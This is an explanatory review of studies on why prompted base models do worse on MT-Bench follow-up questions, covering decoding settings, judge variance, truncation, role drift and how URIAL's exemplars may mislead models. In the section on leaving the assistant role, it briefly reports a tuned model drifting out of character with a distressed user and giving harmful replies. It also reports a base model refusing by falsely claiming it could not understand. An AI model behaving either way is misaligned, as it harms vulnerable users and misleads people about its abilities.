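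Three other results suggest that the penalty doesn't explain most of the excess fall. One comes from base models that Zhao and colleagues ran with the same penalty but no exemplars. Mistral-7B-v0.2 lost 0.84 points, falling from 6.52 to 5.68, and its tuned version lost 0.85 without any penalty. The base model's loss grew to 1.44 only with URIAL. Llama-3.1-8B lost 1.08 points without exemplars and 1.64 with URIAL, while its tuned version lost 0.54. The penalty could explain some of Llama's excess fall, but about half of that excess appeared only when the exemplars were added.

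GPT-4-Base had the largest excess and probably ran without this penalty, because Zhao and colleagues used it through OpenAI's interface, and hosted interfaces generally offer penalties that subtract a fixed amount instead of dividing. Huang and colleagues also found an excess at every size of Llama-2, and they mention greedy decoding but no repetition penalty.

A better test would use a penalty that counts only the tokens of the current answer, as vLLM's presence penalty does, for both the base model and the tuned one. Turning the penalty off would not settle the question, because the base model could then get stuck in loops and lose points for that instead.

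### Temperature

Another decoding setting, temperature, controls how random the choice of tokens is. The software divides every logit by the temperature T before converting it into a probability:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

At a temperature of 1, the model draws tokens according to its own probabilities. Lower temperatures favor the most probable tokens, and a temperature of 0 means greedy decoding. Top-p limits the draw to the most probable tokens, whose probabilities add up to p. With top-p at 1, any token can be drawn.

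MT-Bench normally uses a different temperature for each type of question, while AI2 ran URIAL at 0. Zhao and colleagues found that the choice of temperature alone can raise a base model's score considerably. Under URIAL's decoding settings, Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.61 on opening questions with no exemplars, against 7.00 with URIAL. Its score depended heavily on the temperature without exemplars, but with URIAL it stayed about the same under almost all settings. It dropped clearly only when temperature and top-p were both 1, probably because the model then sometimes sampled a very unlikely token. The tuned version did about equally well under all the settings.

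Temperature is unlikely to explain the excess in these comparisons, because Zhao and colleagues used greedy decoding for both the base and the tuned models that they ran. It could matter in a study using MT-Bench's usual temperatures, which would put an unprompted base model at a disadvantage to its tuned version. The published tests of different temperatures cover only first answers, so the effect on follow-up answers is unknown.

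### Why studies disagree about the same model

Llama-2-7B with URIAL scored 5.75 on opening questions and 3.91 on follow-ups according to AI2, but 4.39 and 2.31 according to Huang and colleagues. The gap between the studies, 1.36 points on the first turn and 1.60 on the second, is about as large as the fall that both set out to measure. Several differences between them could have contributed:

- Judge: GPT-4 is MT-Bench's usual judge, and Zhao and colleagues used it. Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o for their single-question test but do not name their judge for MT-Bench.
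- Compressed weights: Huang and colleagues compressed the weights of the 70B model to 4 bits each. They did not do this to the 7B model, so compression can't explain its low scores.
- Decoding: AI2's script has a repetition penalty of 1.15, and Huang and colleagues mention none.
- Exemplars: AI2 has released several versions of URIAL. The one Zhao and colleagues print has exemplars on renewable energy, an arithmetic problem and frying a turkey. In the version Huang and colleagues used, a refusal to help torture a friend takes the place of the arithmetic problem.

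A stricter judge would probably lower the tuned model's scores too, and they are lower in Huang and colleagues' study (6.54 and 4.88) than in Zhao and colleagues' (7.14 and 5.91). But those differences of 0.60 and 1.03 points are smaller than the base model's, so something specific to the base model's setup, such as the penalty or the exemplars, may account for the rest. GPT-4o is also not an especially strict judge of this model. When Hua and colleagues used it, Llama-2-7B with URIAL scored 5.49 and 3.91, close to AI2's result.

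If the missing penalty lowered Huang and colleagues' scores, then the penalty helps base models more than it hurts them, on both opening questions and follow-ups. Llama-2-7B's score fell by 2.08 points between turns in their study and by 1.84 in AI2's, so there is no sign that leaving out the penalty makes the fall smaller. This is only weak evidence, because the studies differ in many other ways.

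### Few questions and few repeated runs

Greedy decoding should give the same answer every time, but GPT-4, the judge, doesn't always score that answer the same. Zhao and colleagues report first-turn scores of both 6.61 and 6.52 for Mistral-7B-v0.2 with no exemplars, under what appear to be identical settings. They attribute such differences to small fluctuations in the judge's scores.

The choice of questions is a bigger source of uncertainty, and repeated runs on the same questions can't measure it. Each pair's excess fall is an average over 80 conversations. Nobody has published how much the excess varies between conversations, but if its standard deviation were 4 points, the average would have a standard error of 4 / √80, or about 0.45, and a 95% confidence interval of about 0.9 points on either side. The particular questions in MT-Bench could then account for a single model's excess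 of 0.6 points, such as Llama-2-7B's, but not for Llama-3-70B's 2.17 or GPT-4-Base's 2.99.

### Blank replies and the category scores

The same average can also result from slightly worse answers to every follow-up or from complete failures on a few. A reply that contains nothing useful scores 1. If Llama-2-70B's score had dropped only as much as its tuned version's did, its second-turn score would have been 7.27 instead of 6.61. About eight blank replies among the 80 would account for that difference. For GPT-4-Base, the same calculation gives 34 blank replies.

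Blank replies occur even with larger models. In one experiment, Huang and colleagues gave Llama-2 the URIAL rules and the plain labels "Query:" and "Answer:", but no exemplars. On 161 of 200 requests, the 70B model skipped the answer and began a new "Query:". Their software cut the text at that point, so the judge received a blank reply. The 70B model averaged 1.74 out of 5, compared with 3.10 for the 7B model and 3.56 for the 13B model with the same prompt. With exemplars added, the 70B model scored 4.77, so the low score came from the format rather than a lack of ability.

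The MT-Bench category scores from Zhao and colleagues suggest something similar may have happened to GPT-4-Base. Each number below is the average score of 20 answers by a base model prompted with URIAL, ten from each turn.

| Category | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-70B | Llama-3-70B | GPT-4-Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 1.65 | 4.15 | 4.35 | 5.55 |
| Mathematics | 1.60 | 3.60 | 3.80 | 5.98 |
| Reasoning | 3.45 | 6.10 | 4.95 | 6.90 |
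| Extraction | 3.40 | 7.70 | 6.20 | 8.20 |
| Humanities | 8.08 | 9.75 | 8.00 | 5.93 |
| Roleplay | 7.48 | 7.33 | 7.25 | 6.90 |
| Science and engineering | 6.80 | 8.75 | 8.55 | 6.45 |
| Writing | 6.20 | 9.50 | 8.10 | 6.10 |

GPT-4-Base is the best of the four models in the top four categories and the worst in the bottom four. In the humanities, the tuned GPT-4 scores 9.95. If GPT-4-Base's normal answers there averaged 9.5, about eight blank replies out of 20 would lower its average to 5.93.

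Blank replies spread evenly over the categories would not produce this pattern, though. They would lower the humanities score more than the mathematics score, because good humanities answers score higher, but they would not push the humanities below a category where the model's normal answers are worse. To produce the pattern, GPT-4-Base would have to fail more often on questions that call for long, open-ended prose, or write worse prose when it does answer. Replies that are too short, or that a stop string cuts off early, could have the same effect as blank ones.

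Llama-3-70B shows a milder version of the same pattern. It scores slightly higher than Llama-2-70B in coding and mathematics but 1.4 points lower in writing and 1.75 lower in the humanities. It also scores 1.5 points lower in extraction, where answers are often short, so trouble with long prose can't fully explain the gap.

Anyone can check how many replies are blank or cut short for some of the other models, because allenai's *URIAL-Bench* on the model-sharing site Hugging Face includes the saved answers of all three sizes of Llama-2 and several Mistral, Yi and Gemma models.

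## What goes wrong in the replies

A base model can score badly on a follow-up because it loses track of the earlier exchange, stops writing as the assistant, or keeps writing after its answer is complete. These failures have different causes and would need different fixes. Most of the direct evidence comes from first answers, since researchers have published few follow-up replies from base models.

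### Losing the earlier context

A model can lose context by treating the follow-up as a separate question or by ignoring a requirement from the first message that still applies. Suppose a user asks for a three-day meal plan without nuts and then writes, "Now add a fourth day." The model might miss the connection to the meal plan and give general advice on adding a day to a schedule. Or it might write an otherwise sensible fourth day of meals that includes almond pancakes, ignoring the nut restriction.

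The first message is still in the model's input, but the model has to predict whether it still applies. If the user rules out nuts in that message, the restriction normally carries over to the next one in a transcript of a single conversation, but not in a list of unrelated questions and answers, which URIAL's examples resemble.

*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* includes a mild example, a conversation about Bloody Marys in which Llama-2-7B stayed on topic but missed some details of its own recipe. The recipe already had ice cubes, Tabasco sauce and a celery garnish. When the user asked how to make the drink more special, the model's nine suggestions included serving it over ice, adding hot sauce or chili powder, and garnishing it with celery. It also recommended fresh lime juice "instead of bottled", although the recipe used lemon juice. Without a tuned model's version of the conversation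 for comparison, it isn't clear that this problem is specific to base models.

Dropped requirements are harder to attribute to lost context, because prompted base models often miss requirements in the current message too. Huang and colleagues tested Llama-2 on IF-Eval, a set of 541 single prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum length. Under the strict scoring, the 70B base model with URIAL followed 33.6% of the instructions and the tuned version 47.4%. At 7B the figures were 23.6% and 42.9%. A base model that puts almonds in the fourth day's breakfast despite an earlier ban on nuts may therefore just be bad at following instructions. If it still includes almonds when the follow-up repeats the ban, the distance between the messages is not the problem.

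A model can also make the opposite mistake and treat the prompt's examples as part of the conversation. Zhao and colleagues gave the tuned Mistral-7B-v0.2 URIAL's three sample questions without the answers, and it sometimes answered those questions along with the real one. Its first-turn score dropped from 7.92 to 4.29. The score recovered to 6.06 on the second turn, which they attribute to the prompt containing a complete question and answer by then. This was a tuned model with an unusual prompt, but a base model must also work out from the text alone which questions belong to the current user.

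### Leaving the assistant role

A reply departs from the assistant role when it changes voice, comments on the conversation instead of taking part in it, or is written from the user's point of view. Suppose an assistant has written a packing list and the user adds that the trip is in January. The reply "Good point, I'll bring my boots" is in the user's voice, and "The assistant should now revise the list" is commentary. Neither helps the user, though both could plausibly come next in some document.

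Post-training gives a tuned model a default character. A base model has learned to continue text by all sorts of writers, so it has to infer the speaker from the labels, the rules and the earlier replies. With URIAL, these all suggest that the speaker is an assistant, but a follow-up can suggest a different speaker, for example if it is chatty or emotional and reads more like a message to a friend.

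Several results from first answers show how much a base model's assistant voice depends on the prompt. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) found that the base version of Gemma 2 9B mostly repeated the instruction or wrote nonsense when prompted in the tuned version's chat format. For their tests, they changed the label for the reply from "model" to "assistant" and added a colon after each speaker's label. They made both changes at once, so it isn't clear which one mattered. The base version of Qwen 1.5 0.5B had no trouble with its own chat format.

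The refusals that Kissane and colleagues studied also differed in voice. LLaMA 1 7B, a base model whose web data predates ChatGPT, often refused harmful requests in short, blunt statements. Vicuna, an assistant fine-tuned from it, gave long moral explanations. A commenter on the post then tried Pythia 12B, another base model. With plain "User" and "Assistant" labels, it refused 13% of harmful requests. With a two-sentence introduction about a curious user and a helpful, polite AI assistant, it refused all of them, although in many cases it did so by claiming that it didn't understand or couldn't help.

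*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) looked for the assistant character in models' activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. The researchers had three tuned models answer questions in 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost. They averaged each model's activations for each role and looked for the main directions in which the roles differed. In all three models, the main direction ran from fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts to evaluators and consultants, and the default assistant was close to the consultants' end.

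The researchers then ran the base version of Gemma 2 27B on text that its tuned version had written, and found nearly identical directions. Base models therefore seem to distinguish assistant-like characters from others before any post-training. But in base models the assistant direction mainly promotes helpful human types, such as consultants and coaches. A base model that departs slightly from URIAL's assistant character might then write as a human expert, and a judge could easily miss the change. The comparison can't show how often this happens, because the tuned model wrote all the text.

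Tuned models can leave the role too. In one of Lu and colleagues' conversations, Llama 3.3 70B moved steadily away from its assistant character while talking to a simulated user in emotional distress, and eventually gave harmful replies. The tuned models stayed in character during coding, how-to questions and other well-defined tasks. MT-Bench consists largely of such tasks, so if base models behave similarly, leaving the role probably lowers their scores less there than it would in a personal conversation.

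Tuned models often have trouble leaving the assistant role. In *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025), a study of models that simulate users, researchers instructed tuned assistants to play the user, and they slipped back into the assistant role in 20–60% of conversations. Models that the researchers had trained to write as users kept to that role 91–98% of the time. A base model has not been trained for either role, so only the document keeps it in one.

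There is little direct evidence that base models stop acting as the assistant when asked follow-up questions. Llama-2-7B stayed in that role in all four of its replies about the Bloody Mary.

### Running on past the answer

A base model continues documents by default, which becomes a failure when it keeps writing after it has answered. It may write the user's next message, repeat itself or move on to something unrelated. In an invented example, a user asks for the capital of Australia and then for its population. The model gives the correct population, but then writes a new "# Query:" label and a question about the capital of Canada, answers it, and does the same for Chile.

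When a base model keeps writing past the end of its answer, it is correctly copying the pattern of the URIAL prompt, and a better chat format doesn't remove the problem. Huang and colleagues gave the base Llama-2-7B a bare question, and it produced repetitive, meaningless text. When they put the question in ChatML, which marks the start and end of each message, the model gave a sensible answer. It still didn't stop by itself, so their software had to cut the text at the end marker.

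A newer pair of models shows how large the difference in length can be. In *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) gave the same prompts to the base and tuned versions of OLMo-3-7B, which AI2 released in 2025. The base model's replies averaged 433 tokens and the tuned model's averaged 31. Each average covers 840 replies, seven for each combination of 20 test items, two wordings and three descriptions of the situation.

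Running on probably explains much of this gap in length, but Burnat and Davidson didn't measure how much. Their items came from safety tests, and a refusal can be very short, so some of the extra length must come from requests that the base model answered and the tuned model declined. The tuned model refused 48–59% of the time, depending on how the prompt described the situation. The base model refused 26–36% of the time, calculated from the differences they report. The items also had no follow-ups, so the result shows a general habit of the base model rather than a weakness in conversation.

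### How truncation changes what the judge sees

URIAL mostly closes the gap in length. In Lin and colleagues' 2023 test of single questions, Llama-2-7B with URIAL averaged 200 words per answer, and its tuned version averaged 247. For Llama-2-70B, the averages were 171 and 258. The base models' answers were shorter, probably because the exemplars influence answer length and a stop string normally removes any text after the answer.

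When a model keeps writing past the end of its answer, the effect on its benchmark score depends on where the extra text starts and whether the model writes a label that the software recognizes. The cases in this table are invented, and in each one the software cuts the text at "# Query:".

| What the model writes after the follow-up | What the judge sees | Likely effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
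| A complete answer, then "# Query:" and a new question | The complete answer | None |
| "# Query:" straight away | A blank reply | Lowest possible score |
| Half an answer, then "# Query:" | Half an answer | Large loss |
| A complete answer, then the user's thanks and next request, without a label | All of it | Some loss |
| An answer that repeats its last paragraph until the length limit | All of it | Large loss |

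The same habit can therefore be harmless or leave almost no reply. In Huang and colleagues' experiment without exemplars, the 70B Llama-2 usually began a new query instead of answering, and its replies averaged only eight words after the cut. Someone who saw only that average might conclude that the model was too brief.

Unlabeled text can also cause errors a turn later. Suppose a model answers a request for a soup recipe and then adds, in the user's voice and without a label, "Thanks! What about dessert?" The software stores all this as the assistant's first answer. When the real user then writes "Make it vegan", the document contains both the soup recipe and a question about dessert that the user never asked. If the model now suggests a vegan cake, it will seem to have lost the context, but the error began when it kept writing after its first answer.

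A repetition penalty also hides some run-on text before a judge sees the replies. Lin and colleagues used a penalty of 1.1 on base models in their single-question test. Published scores therefore describe a base model together with the software that controls it. That is reasonable if the goal is a usable assistant, but it makes the scores a poor guide to how often the model would run on without that software.

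Like a stop string, a scoring rule can hide a model's rambling. Huang and colleagues also used Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, and checked only the first sentence for the right answer. The base Llama-2-70B, with no prompt beyond the question, scored 42.2 and the tuned version 29.4. They point out that the base model could ramble or repeat itself after the first sentence without losing points. On MT-Bench, where the judge reads the whole reply, the same unprompted model scored far below the tuned version. The tests also measure different skills, so rambling doesn't explain all of the reversal.

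The text that a stop string removes could be useful evidence of whether a model has taken the assistant's answer into account. *Beyond the Assistant Turn* (2026) tests this by having models write the user's next message after an answer. Qwen3.5-27B copied the original question in 78.5% of its attempts, and in every attempt on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B did better at least some of the time. After an answer about a journey from another galaxy, it asked how the assistant had found the distance, which the question had not stated.

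The same check would be easy to run on a base model prompted with URIAL, since the model tends to write the next user message anyway. If those messages are usually about new subjects, the model is treating the document as a list of separate exchanges rather than a conversation. If they are usually follow-ups, poor answers to the real follow-ups probably have some other cause.

### Evidence that base models can use a dialogue history

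*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) suggests that base models are not generally bad at reading a conversation. The study compared how well 120 pairs of base and tuned models from 23 families predicted 10,050 decisions that people had made in multi-round games. In the bargaining game, for example, two players take turns proposing how to split a sum of money, often with a message, and the model predicts whether the human player accepts the latest offer.

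For each decision, the model received the rules and the dialogue so far. Shapira and colleagues compared the probabilities it gave to words such as "accept" and "reject", and measured how well these predictions correlated with what people had done. The base model's predictions correlated better in 213 comparisons and the tuned model's in 22.

The base models outperformed the tuned models only after the first round. In the bargaining game, the tuned models won 61 comparisons and the base models 32 in the first round, but from the second round on the base models won 82 and the tuned models 4. The same reversal occurred in price negotiation, from 39–33 for the tuned models to 56–1 for the base models, and in a game about persuading a buyer, from 30–23 to 31–8. On MT-Bench, however, base models do relatively worse after the first turn.

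Shapira and colleagues argue that post-training pushes a model toward behavior that people approve of. This, they say, helps it predict simple choices, where people tend to choose what is best in theory, but makes its predictions worse when players bluff, retaliate or reward each other for earlier moves. A base model has learned from text in which people do all of these things.

The base models' wins are good evidence against the idea that base models can't use earlier messages, but they are less direct evidence than they appear. A win means only that the base model predicted better than its tuned version, so some wins may come from tuning having made the other model worse. Shapira and colleagues tried to measure how much the base models relied on the dialogue history by running a test without it, but at most five pairs gave usable results.

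The task also leaves the model few ways to fail. It only has to predict one word by a human player, and pretraining teaches it to predict what people write. It doesn't have to write a reply, stop at the right place or stay in the assistant's role. Even so, the base models needed a prompt that ended with an unfinished piece of structured data, which named the field "decision" and opened a quotation mark, so that the next word almost had to be a choice. When Shapira and colleagues replaced this with a looser ending, the probability on the permitted words fell from about 90% to below 10%.

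The main results leave out many such cases. Shapira and colleagues excluded a pair from a game if either model put less than 80% of its probability on the permitted words, or if neither model's predictions correlated reasonably well with people's decisions. Of the 480 possible comparisons (120 pairs in four types of game), 235 remained. The exclusions make sense in a study of prediction, but they remove the base models most inclined to write something other than the permitted words, which would count as a failure in an assistant.

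Together with the results on replies that run on, this suggests that a base model often has the relevant information from earlier messages but doesn't turn it into a suitable reply. URIAL's "# Answer:" label guides the model much less than an open quotation mark after the word "decision" does. The label indicates that an answer comes next, but not how long it should be, who is speaking or whether the previous exchange still matters.

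### Counting the failures

MT-Bench averages don't separate these failures. Two models might get the same second-turn score when one uses context poorly and the other only needs different labels to stop producing blank replies.

Neither Zhao and colleagues nor Huang and colleagues sort the follow-up replies by what went wrong. Huang and colleagues count 161 skipped answers, but these come from single questions and a prompt without exemplars. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the model copies the style of its single-turn exemplars and doesn't adapt to the conversation, which would be a form of lost context. They don't support this with examples of the replies.

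A useful count would need the uncut output of a base model and its tuned version on the same follow-ups. Readers could then mark each reply for lost context, a change of role and running on, with more than one mark allowed because an invented user message can cause all three. The saved answers in AI2's URIAL-Bench are enough to count many cases of lost context, but not to count how often the models ran on if the software had already cut the answers at a stop string.

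## Why single-turn exemplars can make follow-ups worse

Single-turn exemplars help a base model answer like an assistant, but they may be part of why it handles follow-ups badly. In the main experiments, from 2024 and 2025, adding these exemplars to a prompt improved first answers more than follow-up answers, and in some tests follow-up scores fell. The most likely reason is that a list of unrelated exchanges leads the model to predict another unrelated one.

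### From no exemplars to three

When Zhao and colleagues gave Mistral-7B-v0.2 different subsets of URIAL's three exemplars, the first-turn score rose with the number of exemplars and the second-turn score fell, with or without the rules. With all three exemplars, the second-turn score was 0.13 points lower than with no prompt.

A difference that small is close to the judge's inconsistency and proves little. The trend across the subsets is better evidence, but it comes from one model. Three single-turn exemplars don't always lead to worse follow-ups than using none. URIAL slightly raised the second-turn score of Llama-3.1-8B, from 5.17 to 5.31, and in tests by Huang and colleagues it also raised the second-turn scores of all three sizes of Llama-2.

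The gap between the turns is more consistent. This table shows how much each score changed with URIAL. The last row is a tuned model.

| Model | Change on turn 1 | Change on turn 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | +1.64 | +0.57 | −1.07 |
| Llama-2-13B | +1.75 | +0.73 | −1.02 |
| Llama-2-70B | +2.29 | +1.46 | −0.83 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.2 | +0.47 | −0.13 | −0.60 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.70 | +0.14 | −0.56 |
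| Tuned Mistral-7B-v0.2 | −0.34 | −0.70 | −0.36 |

In every row, URIAL helped follow-ups less than opening questions, or hurt them more. The exemplars probably show a base model how to answer a question at all, which helps on both turns, but also do something else that lowers scores on follow-ups. Llama-2 had the most to gain, because without a prompt its two smaller versions averaged less than 3 on opening questions. Mistral-7B-v0.2 already answered fairly well in Zhao and colleagues' setup, so it had a smaller gain to offset the harm to follow-ups.

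Part of the difference for Llama-2 could simply be because follow-ups are harder, and any improvement in a weak model may show up less on harder questions. But that can't explain why a second-turn score would fall.

### The same prompt on a tuned model

A tuned model gives a cleaner test because it is already trained to answer as an assistant and has little to gain from the exemplars. Zhao and colleagues gave parts of the URIAL prompt to the tuned Mistral-7B-v0.2 and averaged the scores over three runs.

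| Prompt | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Second-turn fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added prompt | 7.92 | 7.18 | 0.74 |
| Rules only | 7.80 | 7.15 | 0.65 |
| Rules and one exemplar | 7.54 | 6.82 | 0.72 |
| Rules and two exemplars | 7.70 | 6.84 | 0.86 |
| URIAL (rules and three exemplars) | 7.58 | 6.48 | 1.10 |

The rules alone barely lowered scores. Adding the three exemplars lowered them by another 0.22 points on the first turn and 0.67 on the second. The standard deviations for the full URIAL prompt were only 0.06 and 0.04, so chance variation between runs doesn't explain the loss. One exemplar lowered second-turn scores as much as two did. With one exemplar, the second-turn standard deviation was much larger, at 0.34, probably because some of the exemplars do more harm than others.

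A post-trained model therefore also got worse at follow-ups with three isolated exchanges in its prompt. Some of this may be distraction. According to *LLM Task Interference* (2024), when a user makes several requests of one kind and then switches to another, the earlier requests can harm the next answer. URIAL creates a similar switch before every opening question, which could explain the lower first-turn score. This distraction should be weaker by the follow-up, because the most recent exchange is then on the right subject, but the follow-up score fell about twice as much as the first-turn score.

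### Up to 250 exemplars

Lin and colleagues found that URIAL worked better with three exemplars than with eight. Zhao and colleagues tried many more, up to 50 for Mistral-7B-v0.2 and up to 250 for Llama-3.1-8B, roughly as many as each model's maximum input length allowed. They drew the exemplars at random from SkillMix, a set of 4,000 questions and answers that a GPT-4 model had written, and repeated the draw five times. Each SkillMix question combines two skills, such as planning a training program and using digital tools, and none has a follow-up.

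First-turn scores rose with 3, 10 and 20 exemplars and leveled off by about 30, though Llama's fell slightly after 100. Second-turn scores kept falling as the number of exemplars grew, and for both models they eventually dropped below those of the same base model with no prompt. The pattern was much the same whether or not the prompt also included URIAL's three exemplars, so it doesn't depend on their wording.

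Testing only opening questions would miss this harm to follow-ups. Zhao and colleagues also tried 100 SkillMix examples, one at a time, as a fourth exemplar and kept the one with the best first-turn score. For Llama-3.1-8B, this exemplar raised the first-turn score from 6.95 to 7.61, about as much as dozens of random ones did. But the search used only first-turn scores, so it couldn't reject an exemplar for making follow-ups worse.

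### Exemplars as evidence about the document

A common explanation of how models learn from exemplars also explains how exemplars could do harm. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) starts from the premise that pretraining documents are coherent over long stretches. To predict the next word, a model has to infer what kind of document the text comes from. Given a prompt with several examples, it likewise infers what the examples have in common.

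URIAL's exemplars share the same labels, format and friendly tone, but their subjects are unrelated. A model that imitates the tone may also imitate the changes of subject, and treat the follow-up as the start of another separate exchange.

Zhao and colleagues have some evidence that base models learn from exemplars how the parts of a document relate. They moved each exemplar's answer down one place, so that every question came before the answer to a different question. This lowered Llama-3.1-8B's first-turn score from 6.95 to 5.69 with three exemplars, and from 7.81 to 2.13 with six. Mistral-7B-v0.2 lost almost two points in both cases. The drops were surprising because *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) had found that wrong labels in the examples barely mattered for classification and multiple-choice tasks. In open-ended answering, a model that sees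 answers unrelated to their questions seems to write unrelated answers too. Single-turn exemplars could similarly teach it that each question is unrelated to the previous answer.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how this could work. Suppose that the model considers only two possibilities when it reaches the follow-up. Either the document is a dialogue, in which each exchange builds on the one before, or it is a list of unrelated exchanges. Without any exemplars, the odds are 4 to 1 in favor of a dialogue, a probability of 80%. Each single-turn exemplar adds one change of subject, and a change of subject is half as likely in a dialogue as in a list. By Bayes' rule, each exemplar then halves the odds. After n exemplars:

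odds of a dialogue = 4 × (1/2)ⁿ

probability of a dialogue = odds / (1 + odds)

With three exemplars, the odds are 1 to 2, and the probability has dropped from 80% to 33%. The model would now probably treat the follow-up as a new question, although nothing in the user's conversation has changed.

This simple model makes several predictions:

- Exemplars shouldn't harm first answers, because an opening question has nothing to do with the earlier text whichever kind of document it is. Base models' first-turn scores fit this.
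- Each added exemplar should make follow-ups worse, unless it also helps the model in some other way. This fits Mistral's scores with up to three exemplars and both base models' scores with many.
- Nearly all the harm should come from the first few exemplars. By the tenth, the probability of a dialogue is only 0.4% and has almost no room left to fall. This doesn't fit, since Mistral lost very little with three exemplars and second-turn scores kept falling well beyond that number.

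The last mismatch may come from assuming that every exemplar counts equally. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, measured how evidence from examples builds up in tuned models. They gave Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 sample exchanges in which an assistant answered yes-or-no questions as, for example, a narcissist would. The probability that the model would answer in the same way stayed low at first, then rose quickly and leveled off. A formula with diminishing returns described this well:

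log odds = b + γN^(1−α)

Here b is the model's starting belief, N is the number of examples, γ is the strength of the evidence, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly further examples lose their value. Predictions from the full version of this formula correlated at 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities.

The next table applies the same idea to the invented example. In the last column α is 1/2, so the evidence grows with the square root of the number of exemplars. The starting odds and the effect of the first exemplar are the same in both columns.

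| Single-turn exemplars | Probability of a dialogue, equal evidence | Probability of a dialogue, diminishing evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% |
| 1 | 67% | 67% |
| 3 | 33% | 55% |
| 10 | 0.4% | 31% |
| 50 | Almost 0% | 3% |

The slower version is closer to what Zhao and colleagues observed, which was a small effect at three exemplars and a continuing decline up to 50. This match is only weak support for it, because some value of α would fit almost any gradual decline.

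A more demanding test would compare follow-ups by their wording, which is also evidence of whether the text is a dialogue or a list of separate questions. "Now, explain them again like I'm five" makes no sense as a separate question. If that wording is 20 times as likely in a dialogue as in a list, it raises the odds of a dialogue from 1 to 2 to 10 to 1, or 91%, and the model treats the message as a follow-up. But "Suggest a breakfast for Thursday" makes sense by itself, so a model could easily miss that the user ruled out nuts one message earlier. If this explanation is right, exemplars should do the most harm to follow-ups that look complete but depend on something the user said before. Zhao and colleagues' scores don't separate the two kinds of follow-up.

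The Bayesian picture also shouldn't be taken too literally. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) tested a property that any Bayesian learner must have when the order of the data doesn't matter. If the learner fills in missing data points with its own guesses, its predictions should stay the same on average, since it has learned nothing new. In tests on simple artificial data, Llama-2, Mistral and GPT models sometimes violated this. Falck and colleagues also note that theories in this area usually assume independent examples. Unlike URIAL's exemplars, the turns of a real conversation depend on each other, so a theory that predicts how models learn from separate examples may not predict how they handle follow-ups.

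### Where in the reply the exemplars act

Two experiments show which parts of a reply depend most on the exemplars. Both compare a model's next-token probabilities with and without exemplars while it reads the same text. They measure the difference as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

D(P‖Q) = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

P and Q are the two sets of probabilities, and the sum runs over all possible next tokens. The divergence is zero when the two sets are identical and grows as they differ more.

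Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Take Off the Training Wheels! Progressive In-Context Learning for Effective Alignment*, ran this comparison on 100 conversations with Llama-2-7B. Exemplars changed the probabilities at the start of the user's question, at the separator tokens (the text between the question and the reply) and in the first few tokens of the reply. Later in the reply they made little difference. When the researchers compared two different sets of exemplars as a control, the probabilities at the start of the question still differed, but those at the separator tokens were very similar. Liu and colleagues concluded that the separator tokens probably store what the model has learned about the task from the exemplars.

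A method called Progressive In-Context Alignment (PICA) builds on this result. The model writes its first ten tokens with the exemplars in the prompt and the rest without them. To keep some of the exemplars' influence, PICA also copies the model's internal state at the separator tokens from the first stage into the second. In a test of 805 single questions, Llama-2-7B's win rate against an older OpenAI model was 24.7% without exemplars and 42.5% with exemplars throughout. With exemplars for only the first ten tokens and no copied state, it was 42.1%. The full method reached 45.9%.

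Ten tokens is about the length of "Hello! I'm happy to help you with". After a start like that, a base model apparently needs little more help to finish the answer. Lists are an exception. Liu and colleagues found that PICA often did poorly on requests for a list, where the exemplars' influence rose again at the beginning of each item.

Zhao and colleagues got a similar result with Mistral-7B-v0.2 and 25 SkillMix answers. URIAL substantially changed the model's probabilities for the first few tokens but hardly changed them after that. Fine-tuning the model on only three examples changed the probabilities throughout the answer.

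Neither experiment included a follow-up, but together they suggest how exemplars could make follow-ups worse. The opening words of a reply often determine whether it builds on the earlier exchange. "Here's the same plan with a fourth day" commits the model to revising its earlier answer, while "Hello! Certainly!" could introduce anything. Llama-2-7B's repeated greetings in the Bloody Mary conversation may be a mild case of this problem. If exemplars mainly affect the opening, and make it more likely to sound like the start of a new conversation, a small change in the first few tokens could spoil the whole reply.

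The model may also need the exemplars less by the second turn, because its own first answer is now in the document and can serve as one. The original exemplars then add little about how to answer, but they still set a pattern in which each question is on a new subject. An easy test would be to delete them after the first answer, leaving only the real conversation in the prompt for the follow-up.

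That test might fail, because in both divergence experiments the model read a good answer that it hadn't written itself. Without the exemplars, a base model writing its own reply might start to ramble.

### Imitation of style

Zhao and colleagues give a slightly different explanation: the model copies its exemplars' style. On this view, the model may correctly identify the follow-up as part of the conversation but still respond with a greeting, a numbered list and an offer of further help. That would lower its score when the user wants a short correction or a rewrite in an unusual form.

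One result from Huang and colleagues suggests that the style of the exemplar answers affects follow-ups. For Llama-2-70B, they replaced URIAL's exemplar answers with answers from GPT-4 and put the prompt in the ChatML format. The first-turn score barely changed, from 6.34 to 6.45, but the second-turn score rose from 4.34 to 4.91. The exemplar questions were the same and still unrelated to each other, so something other than the changes of subject must have been lowering the second-turn score. The new format probably doesn't explain the gain, because changing only the format for Llama-2-13B slightly lowered the second-turn score, from 2.78 to 2.66.

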